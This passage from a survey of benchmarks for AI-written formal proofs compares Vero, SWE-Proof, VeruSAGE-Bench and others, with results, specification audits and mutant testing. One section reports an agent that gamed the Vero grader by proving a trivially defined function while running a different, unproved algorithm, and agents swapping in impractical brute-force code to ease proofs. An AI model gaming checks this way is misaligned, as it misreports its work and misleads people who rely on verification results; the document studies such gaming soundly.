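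The models depended heavily on feedback from Verus. Sonnet 4.5 wrote a correct proof on its first attempt for only 3% of the tasks. Repeated attempts can also reveal errors in a specification. One unproved lemma in Atmosphere stated roughly this:

```
if s is a non-empty list, then
s without its first element does not contain s[0]
```

After several failed proof attempts, Sonnet 4.5 found that the list [1, 1] is a counterexample and proposed adding the condition that `s` has no repeated elements. In the same file, it identified five specifications that needed changes and then proved all ten lemmas that people had left unproved. The human experts agreed with all five changes.

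Deleting the lemma statements raised Opus 4.5's average cost from about $14 to $52 per task, although the two averages cover different sets of tasks. On the Anvil controller, it cost $96 per task and proved 41% of the tasks. The human proofs for Anvil often depend on inductive invariants, which people find by strengthening a property until every step of the system preserves it.

### Missing lemmas and scattered definitions

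In *SEVERUS*, Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026) object that VeruSAGE-Bench supplies the lemmas and all the necessary context. They start with a complete proof and remove its supporting lemmas in stages, called levels. For example, one function checks whether a list is sorted and contains no value more than twice. Its proof uses 17 lemmas, which yield 24 levels. At level 1 the agent must prove one lemma, and at level 24 it must prove the function with none of the original lemmas available.

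In November 2026, with a limit of $5 per attempt, GPT-6 Sol solved the final level for 52 of 60 sampled targets but could reliably solve only 35% of all the levels. The percentage is low because the eight targets it failed had the largest proofs, with at least 86 levels each, and accounted for most of the levels.

In VeruSAGE-Bench, the model also does not have to find definitions in other files. *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models* (Zhong and Si, 2025) introduced RVBench, which instead leaves its 755 tasks inside four Verus projects with 3,464 functions in 337 modules. An early system using GPT-4o solved fewer than 20% of the tasks.

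Finding the relevant code and lemmas in a project can be a large part of the difficulty. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVERUS*, tested a system based on Claude Sonnet 4 on 166 tasks from the memory-management module of Asterinas, an operating-system kernel. The system proved 52 of them. It proved 10 without its index of code dependencies, and 7 without its descriptions of the project's lemmas. Newer models may need less help. In a small trial for VeruSAGE-Bench, Sonnet 4.5 proved all three of the IronKV tasks it attempted inside the whole project, at about twice the usual cost. But on one of two Atmosphere tasks, it used up its token quota, after more than $40, without finding a proof.

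Other benchmarks cover different languages and kinds of code:

- *VeriSoftBench* has 500 proof tasks from open-source formal-methods projects in Lean. Researchers can supply either a selected context or the full repository.
- *s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) asks for proofs about cryptographic assembly code that is already in use, in the proof assistant HOL Light. The proofs cover only whether the code computes the right answer, and not, for example, whether its running time could leak a secret key.
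- NTP4VC, from Xu, Luan and colleagues (2026) in *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions*, has 600 verification conditions, half of them from C code such as parts of the Linux kernel. The team deleted the human hints that had made them easy for automatic provers.

In January 2026, the best model proved 2.08% of the conditions in NTP4VC in one attempt. In October, Ganguly and colleagues resolved 597 of the 600, proving 588 and refuting nine. The conditions come from programs that had passed verification, so the refutations suggest that some conditions were altered or translated incorrectly. Proof-only scores are also high in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). In *RAIN*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) proved 90.3% of a sample of theorems from Rocq projects.

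None of these benchmarks requires a system to recognise that its own code is hard to prove correct, change it, and repair the proofs that the change breaks elsewhere. The system also receives a suitable specification for every function. The VeruSAGE-Bench team says it has no evidence that models can divide a project's overall goal into such specifications or fix bugs in the code while writing the proofs.

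### How Vero represents a repository

Vero tests some of these missing skills. Ye and colleagues translated 43 repositories into Lean, 13 from formally verified projects in Dafny, Verus and Coq, including IronKV and Vest, and 30 from Python. The repositories include smart contracts, cryptography, date arithmetic and graph algorithms, and have 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. The 13 from formally verified projects average 36 functions each, compared with 9 for the Python ones, and account for 1,206 of the specifications.

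Each repository fixes its data types, the input and output types of its functions, and its specifications. A structure called `RepoImpl` has one slot for each function. For a small bank, it looks like this:

```
RepoImpl:
  createAccount : account ID, ledger → ledger
  accountExists : account ID, ledger → true or false
  getBalance    : account ID, ledger → a balance, or nothing
```

A value of this type is a complete set of implementations. Every specification is a predicate over the whole set, even if it mentions only some of the functions. One specification for the bank is

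```
spec(impl):
  for every id and ledger,
  if impl.accountExists(id, ledger) = false, then
  impl.getBalance(id, impl.createAccount(id, ledger)) = 0
```

This relational specification requires a new account to have a balance of zero. The format also separates a specification from any particular program, so the same predicate can be applied to the reference implementation or to the agent's own, and Lean can express the claim that no implementation satisfies it.

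Vero has a proof-only mode, in which `RepoImpl` contains the reference functions, and a code-and-proof mode, in which the agent writes the functions in `RepoImpl`.

Language-model agents build each repository by listing the original's definitions, selecting which to include, planning the Lean modules and translating the definitions. A person must approve each stage before the next starts. Python projects have no formal specifications, so an agent drafts them in ordinary language from the documentation and tests, then writes them in Lean once a person has approved the draft. Each repository took between several hours and a few days of human work, plus about $60 in model costs. The Lean translations are new, so an agent being tested can't have memorised published Lean solutions, though it may know the original code or proofs.

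### Results in August 2026

Each agent had 90 minutes per repository and full access to Lean. The table gives the number of repositories in which each agent proved every specification, followed by the share of all 2,705 specifications it proved.

| Model and reasoning effort | Code-and-proof | Proof-only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 27 of 43; 87.3% | 25 of 43; 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 8 of 43; 59.5% | 10 of 43; 72.8% |
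| GPT-5.5, medium | 2 of 43; 65.0% | 6 of 43; 60.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, extra high | 2 of 43; 47.0% | 2 of 43; 45.7% |

GPT-5.5 with extra-high effort completed 7 of the 13 formal repositories and 20 of the 30 Python ones in code-and-proof mode. These groups are too small for the difference in completion rate to mean much. Every agent failed to complete the same ten repositories in both modes. GPT-6 models have since appeared, so the best current result is probably higher.

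The time limit cut off 223 of the 344 runs, and the Claude models were often still writing proofs when it did. In code-and-proof mode, Opus 4.8's median run had 195 lines of proof after half an hour and 811 at the end. GPT-5.5 with extra-high effort had written 833 lines within two minutes.

Scoring by specifications proved can rank the same agents differently from scoring by repositories completed. In code-and-proof mode, GPT-5.5 with medium effort proved more specifications than Opus 4.8 but completed only two repositories, while Opus completed eight. Opus proved nothing in eight others, and GPT-5.5 left many partly done.

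Ye and colleagues prefer to count complete repositories, partly because any unproved specification may hide a bug. This matters especially when the agent writes the code, since a missing proof can mean that the code is wrong. But the count ignores how close an agent came. By this count, GPT-5.5's best run failed on both `cachetools`, a caching library, where it left one of 74 specifications unproved, and `dedekind_reals`, a formal construction of the real numbers, where it left all 82 unproved.

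The grading rules also affect the count. The same run proved all 53 specifications for `base58`, a text encoding, but 28 of the proofs used `native_decide`, a tactic that checks a claim by running compiled code. The grader accepted the other 25 proofs and rejected these because Lean's small kernel had not checked every step. If the rules had allowed `native_decide`, `base58` would have been the 28th complete repository.

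### Why agents prove most specifications but finish fewer repositories

An average repository has 63 specifications. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 87.3% chance of proving each one, its chance of completing such a repository would be

```
0.873⁶³ ≈ 0.0002
```

or about 1 in 5,000. It completed 27 of 43 because specifications in the same repository tend to succeed or fail together. Of its 343 unproved specifications, 321 were in just nine repositories.

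Shared lemmas explain much of this. Across the agents' 82 complete solutions, helper lemmas typically took up more than 70% of the proof text. In 80 of the 82, at least two specifications used the same helper, and in 65 at least five did. Finding the right lemma can therefore let an agent finish a whole group of proofs that it would otherwise fail.

One repository, `deposit_sc`, is a smart contract that records deposits in a tree of hashes. GPT-5.5 wrote 99 helper lemmas to prove its 79 specifications. One specification states that recording a batch of deposits has the same result as recording them one at a time. A direct induction on the batch gets stuck after the first deposit, because the agent has not shown that the new state is still valid. GPT-5.5 proved a stronger statement instead:

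```
if s is valid and has room for all the deposits in vs,
then after recording vs:
    the state is valid,
    its deposits are those of s followed by vs, and
    its height, merge function and default value are those of s
```

Each further deposit preserves all these facts, so the induction succeeds. The lemma about folds from any starting value solved the same kind of problem for the list maximum.

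Helper lemmas can depend on other helpers, which makes a chain. Ye and colleagues measured the length of these chains in GPT-5.5's complete proof-only solutions, then checked how often the other seven combinations of model and mode had proved the same specifications:

| Helper chain in GPT-5.5's proof | Proved in code-and-proof | Proved in proof-only |
|---|---|---|
| none | 83.9% | 80.1% |
| four or more levels | 50.6% | 39.1% |

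Another agent might find a proof with a shorter chain, so chain length is only a rough measure of difficulty. The length is also known only for the repositories that GPT-5.5 completed, which leaves out the hardest ones.

For `piggybank`, a smart contract that stores money, every agent proved the same 17 specifications in both modes and failed the same six. The 17 describe a single call, such as a failed attempt to insert a negative amount. The other six concern every state the blockchain can reach, or a whole history of calls. One requires the balance in the contract's own records to equal its balance on the blockchain whenever it has no outgoing transactions waiting. Proving this takes an invariant that holds at the start and continues to hold through every possible transaction, including while a transaction is waiting.

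### Module boundaries, definitions and repeated calls

Ye and colleagues compared specifications within the same repository and found that those mentioning another module or several different functions were only slightly harder than others. This gives little support to the idea that repositories are hard because their specifications involve code in several modules. Failure rates were 14.9 percentage points higher for specifications that used a definition supplied by the benchmark, and 11.7 points higher for those that called one function repeatedly. The pattern was the same for all four agents in both modes.

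Proofs about repeated calls often need induction, as in `deposit_sc`. A supplied definition can depend on several others, and the agent may have to prove facts about each of those before it can use the first.

This result is consistent with the difficulties models have on DafnyComp, where they have to write the specifications themselves. Vero's specifications are fixed, and its Lean proofs can use the bodies of functions from other modules. Boundaries between pieces of code may be much harder to handle when an agent has to decide what to guarantee across them.

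### Replacing the algorithm

In code-and-proof mode, an agent can choose a program that makes the proof easier. The `munkres` repository assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Its reference program is a 409-line version of the Hungarian algorithm, which is efficient but complicated. In proof-only mode, no agent proved more than 12 of the 19 specifications, because the other seven require proving that the algorithm finds the lowest-cost assignment.

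Three of the agents proved all 19 after writing a different program that tries every possible assignment and keeps the cheapest. Its correctness follows by induction on the list of assignments, but 20 workers and 20 jobs have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, too many to try in practice. GPT-5.5 proved 24 of the 49 specifications for `sortedcontainers`, a library of sorted collections, when it had to verify binary search. It proved all 49 after replacing binary search with a scan from the start of the list.

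Both programs count as complete solutions, because the specifications set no limit on running time.

Agents seldom changed their code when they struggled with a proof. In `galoistools`, which does algebra with polynomials, Opus 4.8 wrote a function that behaved like one of the benchmark's definitions but was written differently. It then needed a lemma that the two were equal, and its attempts appear in 16 files. It could have rewritten its function to match the definition, which would have made the lemma trivial.

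During development, one submission went further and proved a different program from the one that ran. The task was to find the lowest-weight path through a graph. The agent defined its function as whatever number satisfied the specification, so the proofs were trivial. It then used a Lean attribute to run an ordinary shortest-path algorithm instead. That algorithm agreed with the reference on 20,440 test graphs, but the proofs didn't cover it. Strengthening the specification wouldn't have helped, because the function's definition would have changed with it. The grader now rejects any code that uses this attribute.

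### Proving that the benchmark is wrong

Vero also lets an agent prove that a task contains an error. It accepts three kinds of evidence:

1. In proof-only mode, a proof that the reference program violates at least one specification.
2. In code-and-proof mode, a proof that no implementation can satisfy a particular specification.
3. In code-and-proof mode, a proof that no implementation can satisfy a group of specifications together, although each can be satisfied separately.

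A person then examines the proof and corrects the benchmark. The second kind would catch a specification like the one for CLEVER's problem 152, which no program can meet.

An example of the third kind comes from a translated library for checking website certificates. One specification required a function to recognise the character `=` as padding in encoded text. Another required the same function to reject every character with a code between those of `9` (57) and `A` (65). The code of `=` is 61, so the two requirements conflict. The error had passed human review and Lean's type checks. GPT-5.5 proved the contradiction, and the team excluded `=` from the second specification.

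Another specification required that combining two lists of bits preserve the length of the first. The reference program stops at the end of the shorter list, so combining [1, 0, 1] with [1] gives a list of length 1. The team added the condition that both lists have the same length.

Audits during development found 38 faulty specifications in nine repositories, and the team fixed all of them before the August tests. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 and OpenAI's Codex agent found 30, with 25 in common. A standard estimate that assumes the two searches were independent puts the total at 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40, which would leave about two undiscovered. The true number could be considerably higher, because agents tend to find the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones, and because 16 of the 38 came from a single repository.

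The audit can show that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that the reference program violates it, but even with better agents it could not show that a satisfiable specification describes the right behaviour. For example, a sorting specification that did not require the output to keep the original elements would pass if the reference program sorted correctly. Ye and colleagues rely on human review to catch such errors, and for the 13 formal repositories they also compare the Lean specifications with the originals.

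## SWE-Proof, which adds formal specifications to real bug reports

Vero verifies whole repositories, but it gives the agent every specification, whereas a developer who fixes a bug usually has only a report in ordinary language. Ma and colleagues built SWE-Proof from the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, all from Python projects. Each issue includes a GitHub report, the project's code before the fix, the developers' own fix (the reference patch) and hidden tests. The team added a formal specification, an implementation and a proof to each issue, with separate versions for Lean, Velvet and Nagini, a verifier for annotated Python code.

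### From a bug report to a proof

One report is about Matplotlib, a plotting library. When a user draws a histogram as an outline, the axis doesn't stretch to fit all of it, because Matplotlib computes the plot's bounds from a simplified set of points. Suppose the outline passes through (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 1), and the simplification drops the middle point. The computed height is then 1, and the plot cuts off the peak at 5.

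The specification describes the correct bounds for a list of points `verts`. In simplified notation, it is

```
if verts is empty, there is no box
otherwise the box (xmin, xmax, ymin, ymax) satisfies:
    xmin ≤ x ≤ xmax and ymin ≤ y ≤ ymax for every (x, y) in verts
    some point has x = xmin, and some point has x = xmax
    some point has y = ymin, and some point has y = ymax
```

This specification is like the one for the list maximum, applied to four sides, and it also allows only one answer, which is (0, 2, 0, 5) for the three points above. It includes no method for finding the box, so it doesn't restate the program.

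The fixed code gets its points from an existing function, `sampledVertices`, which can either simplify the points or keep them all. The fix doesn't change this function, so the benchmark assumes one fact about it, called an *axiom*:

```
sampledVertices(verts, false) = verts
```

With simplification off, the function returns exactly the original points. The implementation calls it in this mode, starts with a box around the first point and widens the box as it goes through the rest. The proof uses the axiom to replace the function's output with `verts`, then shows that the loop finds the right box. An implementation that used the simplified points would fail, because the axiom doesn't cover that mode.

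Matplotlib cannot run the Lean code, so the task also has a Python patch that makes the same change. Ma and colleagues claim that a Python patch will pass the hidden tests if it is equivalent to a verified implementation.

### Axioms for unchanged code

To verify `sampledVertices` as well, the team would have to verify every function it calls, directly or indirectly. In a real project this soon becomes too much for a verifier, and the source code of some library functions isn't available. Using an axiom for the first unchanged function avoids verifying that function and everything it calls. The axiom can be much weaker than a full specification because it only has to state what the proof needs.

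An agent drafts each axiom and revises it after two kinds of test. The first runs the real function on many inputs and checks whether any output violates the axiom. In the second, the verifier attempts the proof, and a failure may mean that the axiom is too weak.

The guarantee depends on these axioms. If `sampledVertices` sometimes dropped a point even with simplification off, Lean would accept the proof even though Matplotlib would still cut off the histogram. An axiom could also assume the behaviour that the fix is supposed to produce, so the benchmark rejects any axiom about a function that the reference patch changes.

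The number of axioms depends heavily on the verifier. Across the 500 issues, the Nagini versions use 264 axioms, the Velvet versions 80 and the Lean versions 3. For 350 issues, no version needs any. In one Django issue, for example, Django should clear an object's identifier in memory after deleting the matching single row from a database. The Nagini version has an axiom about the function that removes the row. The Velvet version avoids one by taking the number of removed rows as an input, but it guarantees nothing about the removal itself. The Lean version proves its theorem for every possible rule about which objects qualify for this fast deletion, so it doesn't have to assume anything about the actual rule.

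### The main checks

Each task must pass 13 checks, including these five:

1. The reference implementation verifies.
2. The buggy version fails against the same specification.
3. The verifier rejects at least 80% of the mutants of the reference implementation.
4. The axioms hold when the real functions run on test inputs.
5. The specification doesn't reveal the fix.

The second check alone would allow weak specifications. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues formalised six SWE-bench bugs by hand, aiming only for specifications that separate the buggy code from the fixed code. One bug is in a function that should generate *derangements*, which are rearrangements of a list that leave no element in its original place. The buggy code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list, so for [1, 0] it accepted [1, 0] itself. The specification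 exposes the bug by requiring every accepted candidate to differ from the original list at every position, but a function that rejected every candidate would also satisfy this requirement.

Mutants help to catch such gaps. Across SWE-Proof and its extension to a second benchmark, the verifiers rejected 99.17% of 25,457 mutants. The required rate is 80% because some mutants change things that the specification deliberately leaves open. Language models also write wrong programs aimed at particular weaknesses, which the verifier must reject, and correct programs that differ from the reference, which it must accept. In Lean and Velvet, a rejection counts only if there is an input on which the program violates the specification, since a failed proof could mean that the search for a proof was too short.

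For the fifth check, a script searches the specification for text that gives away the fix, and a language model tries to reconstruct the fix from the specification. Sometimes a specification has to reveal part of the fix to agree with the hidden test. In one scikit-learn issue, the report proposes capping a list of thresholds at 1, but the developers' fix puts infinity at the start of the list, and the test requires this. The specification must therefore mention infinity, although the report never does. The team kept and labelled such issues, which affect 11 specifications in Lean, 17 in Nagini and 37 in Velvet.

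### Three connections that no proof covers

The proof connects the implementation to the specification, given the axioms. Three other connections rest on tests and on review by language models:

- **The report and the specification.** No proof can show that a formal statement matches what somebody meant in ordinary language.
- **Each axiom and the real function.** Tests on the real functions produced 25.7 million observations without a violation, but they cannot cover every input.
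- **The verified implementation and the Python patch.** The team compared the reference implementations with the repaired projects on about 188 million inputs and found no disagreement. For Lean and Velvet, however, the comparison used a Python translation written by an agent, which Ma and colleagues call the weakest link in the guarantee.

### Patches that pass the tests

The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on all 500 issues. Ranges cover the three verifiers.

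| Help given to the model | What counts as a pass | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | hidden tests | 85.0% |
| none | hidden tests, and an audit finds no counterexample | 58.2% |
| a verifier, with instructions to write a specification | hidden tests | 83.8–85.6% |
| location of the fix | hidden tests | 88.2% |
| correct formal specification and a verifier | hidden tests | 94.0–96.2% |
| correct formal specification and a verifier | hidden tests, and a verified implementation that matches the patch | 93.6–95.0% |
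| correct specification in structured English | hidden tests | 97.8% |
| correct specification in structured English | hidden tests, and an audit finds no counterexample | 80.0% |

Without help, the model passed the hidden tests on 425 issues. For each of these patches, a language model tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the reference patch would pass, and it succeeded for 134. Ma and colleagues describe this as about a quarter of the passing patches, but it is 31.5% of them and 26.8% of all 500 issues. They also write in one appendix that nobody had run this audit, although they include it in both the results table and the list of completed runs.

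The hidden tests are incomplete. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), running all the developers' tests exposed errors in 68 of 877 passing patches.

A patch that behaves differently from the reference isn't necessarily wrong, though. In the same study of 877 patches, automatically generated tests found suspicious differences in 260. People examined 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified, but for 53 of the 500 issues the new tests required details specific to the reference patch. Ma and colleagues try to discard such tests in their audit, but they use a language model to search for the counterexamples and help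 decide which ones matter. The true share of wrong patches may therefore be lower than 31.5%.

### How much a correct specification helps

With a correct formal specification, the average score rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. Part of this gain comes from learning where to make the change, since the specification identifies the relevant functions. The location alone raised the score to 88.2%, which leaves 6.9 points for the specification and verifier. But in four repeated runs, the average was 92.3% with the location alone and 96.4% with a Nagini specification, so the specification and verifier added only about 4 points. They added nothing beyond the location for the 71 fixes that changed more than one file.

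The specification may also supply requirements missing from the report. Language models wrote the specification with access to the reference patch and the hidden tests, and adjusted it until it was strong enough to match those tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 issues that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In one SymPy issue, the report describes one bug but the tests cover three, so a specification that matches those tests would reveal the other two to the model.

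Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap left by incomplete tests. They cite the drop under stricter scoring, which was from 97.8% to 80.0% for the structured English version but less than one percentage point on average for the formal versions. These drops are not directly comparable because the stricter scoring differed. For patches written from English specifications, the team ran an audit that searched for counterexamples. For the formal versions, it required the code to pass a verifier and checked that the patch matched the verified code, but it didn't run the counterexample audit.

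### Specifications the model wrote itself

Telling the model to write its own specification and verify an implementation against it did not raise the average score, which was 84.8%, compared with 85.0% without help. One likely reason is that a model that misunderstands the bug report can make the same mistake in both the specification and the patch. In about three quarters of the Nagini runs that required both a specification and a verified implementation, the model edited the project before it had verified an implementation, so the proof usually came too late to guide its first attempt.

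In a separate test, the model wrote only a specification, plus an implementation to show that the specification could be met. Three language-model auditors judged each specification, and on average 56% passed (46.0% in Nagini, 60.0% in Velvet and 61.4% in Lean). The model rarely had trouble with the proofs, and in each of four Nagini runs at least 499 of the 500 implementations verified.

The most common fault, found in 42.5% of specifications, was that they did not cover all the behaviour the issue requires. Ma and colleagues call this a lack of *faithfulness*. For example, a program might lose a date's time zone both when it saves a file and when it loads one. A specification could describe the saving function correctly but place no requirements on the loading function. In a single-function benchmark, nobody has to decide which functions need a specification.

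The results also varied from run to run. Over the four Nagini runs, the model's specification passed every time for 24% of the issues, never for 28%, and in only some runs for the rest.

When the model wrote both a specification and a patch, the specification failed the audit for 92.3% of the issues the model didn't resolve and 50.5% of those it did. The model therefore often fixed a bug without being able to specify the fix. These results don't show that better specifications would have produced better patches, because harder issues could make both the specification and the patch more likely to fail.

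### What SWE-Proof measures

Language models wrote SWE-Proof's specifications, axioms, implementations and proofs, and also carried out the audits. Verifiers and tests settled many disputes, but they cannot show whether a specification matches the bug report. Ma and colleagues say that the tasks they inspected by hand were correct and that checking every task this way isn't practical. Amrollahi and colleagues want human experts to review each specification when a benchmark is built, although the errors in CLEVER show that people miss many faults too. The released specifications have also changed since the experiments, and 449 of the 500 in Nagini differ from the versions the model received.

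SWE-Proof's tasks come from real bug reports, but their formal parts are small. A fix changes two functions and 14 lines on average, and the median fix changes seven lines in one file. The median Nagini specification covers one function and needs no axiom. A typical task therefore tests whether a model can find, understand and specify one function in a large project, but provides little evidence of whether it can coordinate specifications across many modules.

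The hidden-test score also has little room left to rise. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports a top score of 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified in September 2026, higher than Opus 4.8's average with a correct specification. Memorization may contribute to such scores, since OpenAI found that every model it tested could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for some issues. The 56% for writing specifications leaves more room for improvement. The formal specifications were also new, although a model that remembers a fix could still use it as a guide.

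### The extension to SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has larger tasks, averaging nine functions and 146 changed lines. Ma and colleagues applied their method to its 266 Python tasks, which come from three projects, and built 242 (91%) for all three verifiers. Two more worked with only some of the verifiers. The other 22 failed with all three because their changes don't affect any value that a specification can describe. Sixteen of these only rename or move code, so the old and new versions compute the same results.

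The larger fixes did not lead to larger specifications. The Nagini versions cover an average of 1.22 functions per task, compared with 1.41 for SWE-bench Verified, because much of a large patch is routine changes around a small core.

A correct specification didn't help Opus 4.8, which passed the hidden tests on 61.2% of the 242 tasks without one and on 55.8% to 59.9% with one. Ma and colleagues suggest that the specification drew the model's attention to the core of the change and away from the rest. When the model wrote its own specification, its score fell to about 50%. In a separate test, between 31.0% and 49.2% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit.

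The counterexample audit reduced the unaided score from 61.2% to 17.4% by rejecting about 106 of 148 passing patches. Faults in the original tasks make both figures hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tasks' tests reject correct patches, and others accept incomplete ones.

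## What a more diverse benchmark would need

Vero and SWE-Proof each leave out part of what software developers do. The table compares them with other benchmarks by the software they test and where their specifications come from. It includes AutoSpec, for which Li and Wang (2026) translated 159 Rust programs into Lean with a modified version of Aeneas and wrote the specifications by hand.

Under "machine integers", "yes" means ordinary tasks include a check for overflow. "Some" and "rare" are rough judgements, not counts. The last column shows what was public before the benchmark appeared.

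| Benchmark | Source of programs | Functions per task | Shared state | Machine integers | Concurrency | Who wrote the specifications | Main checks on them | Already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | GitHub, textbook programs | about 2 | some | rare | rare | mostly the original programmers | Dafny verifies the code | code and proofs |
| Vericoding | puzzles, documentation, older benchmarks | usually 1 | rare | in Verus | none | mostly language models | compiler, language model, human sample | some code and proofs |
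| AlgoVeri | textbook algorithms | 1 | rare | in Verus | none | experts | Lean proofs for the hardest | algorithms |
| CLEVER, VERINA | exercises and puzzles | 1 | none | rare | none | people | human review | code, few proofs |
| VeriContest | contest problems | 1 | none | yes | none | experts, then an agent | at least two experts, mutants | code |
| AEGIS | contest problems | 1 | none | yes | none | language model | random tests, prover | code |
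| AutoSpec | algorithm collections, contests | 1 | rare | in some tasks | none | people | tests, reviewing agent | much of the code |
| DafnyComp | chained puzzles | 2 to 5 | none | rare | none | language model | Dafny verifies the code | separate functions |
| Lean4Commit0 | software libraries | about 5 | some | rare | rare | research team | tests, mutants, language model | original code |
| VeruSAGE-Bench | verified Rust systems | 1, within a large system | yes | yes | some | original developers | the systems' own proofs | most code and proofs |
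| Vero | whole repositories | 17 on average | yes | rare | rare | original developers, or agents | human review, refutations | original code, some proofs |
| SWE-Proof | Python bug reports | usually 1 | some | rare | rare | language models | mutants, tests, language models | bug fixes |

### Missing kinds of software

Eight of these 13 benchmarks draw mainly on exercises, puzzles and textbook algorithms. VeriContest, AEGIS, DafnyComp and VeriEquivBench all include problems from LeetCode. Sorting, dynamic programming and loops over lists therefore appear repeatedly. Only VeruSAGE-Bench and Vero regularly include state that many functions share.

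Floating-point arithmetic is almost absent from these benchmarks. VeriContest excluded it and Aeneas has no model of it, so Li and Wang replaced floating-point numbers with exact rational or real numbers. In exact arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ is 1, but in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic it is 0 because the format cannot represent 10¹⁶ + 1. A proof about the exact version doesn't reveal this rounding error.

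Ye and colleagues say Vero does not cover concurrent and temporal protocols or maintaining existing proofs. Concurrent programs run several threads at once, and a proof must cover every order in which their steps can occur. Two threads of ten steps each have 184,756 possible orders. Temporal properties describe behaviour over time, such as that every request eventually gets a reply.

VeruSAGE-Bench has a few proofs of both kinds. Its Node Replication library lets threads share a data structure, and its Anvil proofs show that a controller eventually brings a server cluster to the requested state. SysMoBench goes further, with tasks that involve modelling real distributed systems in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent designs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that leading AI models scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the actual code.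 When asked to model the database Etcd, Claude essentially returned a published description of Raft, the protocol that Etcd uses. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. SysMoBench covers part of the gap, but its tasks don't include proving a system's code correct.

No benchmark in the table tests proof maintenance, which is routine in practice. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, and found that changes to the code or tools typically require many proof repairs. A project's version history could supply tasks, each with an old proof and the changed code. DafnyBench's team may have discarded some suitable tasks when it removed files that newer versions of Dafny no longer accepted.

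Some software may have no complete specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define what an engine must do, but a good seat depends on taste and the person sitting in it. A benchmark could still include particular properties of an interface, such as whether a button ever appears off the screen.

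### Counting distinct problems

To test for variety, a benchmark's developers can merge translations and near-copies, then check how evenly the remaining problems fall into groups. Ecologists use a formula for the effective number of species that also works here. If the groups contain shares `p₁`, `p₂` and so on of the problems, then

```
effective number of groups = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)
```

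Ten equal groups give 10, and a benchmark with nearly all its problems in one group gives a number close to 1.

The vericoding benchmark has eight sources, but FVAPPS supplies 4,006 of about 6,400 distinct problems, so the effective number of sources is 2.4. FVAPPS and the APPS tasks both come from APPS, and counting them as one source lowers the number to 1.8. AutoSpec is about a fortieth of the size, but it covers nine domains, including cryptography, graphs and matrices, and its effective number of domains is 7.4. The comparison is rough because one source can cover several domains.

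A high number doesn't guarantee that the groups are the right ones. AutoSpec's programs are all self-contained algorithms, so developers should also list the kinds of software they want to cover before they collect tasks.

### Mutants and alternative programs

Several of these benchmarks use mutants to check specifications, as programmers have long done for test suites. A typical mutant has `<` replaced with `≤`, a constant changed by 1 or a line deleted. Here are three mutants of `maxFold`, the earlier program that finds the largest number in a list. The last two columns compare the full specification with a weak one that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element.

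| Change | Example input | Output | Full specification | Weak specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use `min` instead of `max` | [7, 3, 5] | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| start from 0 | [−3, −1] | 0 | rejects | accepts |
| start from the last element | [7, 3, 5] | 7 | accepts | accepts |

The third mutant is still correct. The fold goes through the whole list, so starting from any of its elements gives the maximum. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score:

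```
mutation score = mutants rejected / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)
```

The full specification scores 2 out of 2 and the weak one 1 out of 2.

No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant. Developers can instead count only mutants whose output differs from the original's on some test input. Some tasks allow several correct answers, so somebody still has to decide whether the different output is wrong.

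A high score is more convincing when there are many mutants. If a specification rejects all of `n` randomly chosen mutants, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of similar mutants it would accept is roughly 3/`n`, or 5% for 60 mutants. Real bugs may differ from the mutants more than the mutants differ from one another. For instance, a program can leave out a whole feature, while most mutants change only a line.

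Mutants also can't show that a specification is too strict. A specification that requires exactly the original program's output rejects every mutant that changes the output, but it also rejects correct programs with different outputs. A second test is to verify at least two programs that use different algorithms and, where the task allows several answers, return different answers. For the list maximum, these could be `maxRec` and `maxFold`. Neither test detects a misunderstanding of the task that affects the specification and all the programs in the same way.

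### Dependencies between functions

A task can contain many functions that hardly depend on each other. Developers can check for this by deleting one function's postcondition at a time and running the verifier on the other functions. If every other proof still succeeds, no other proof relied on that postcondition. In Lean, they would also have to hide the function's code, since proofs can use it directly. The share of deletions that break another proof measures how closely the functions are connected.

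The CryptoProver system, described in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong et al., 2026), suggests a good format for such tasks. The team kept the specifications fixed for the public functions in curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library used by the messaging app Signal, and supplied a trusted library of definitions and mathematical facts. An agent then wrote the internal specifications and the proofs. The agent gained nothing by writing weak internal specifications, because proofs that needed the missing guarantees would fail. A benchmark in this format would need expert specifications only for the public functions.

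With Claude Fable 5, the work took 11.4 hours and cost $467. The library's original developers reported that three people took five months to verify it.

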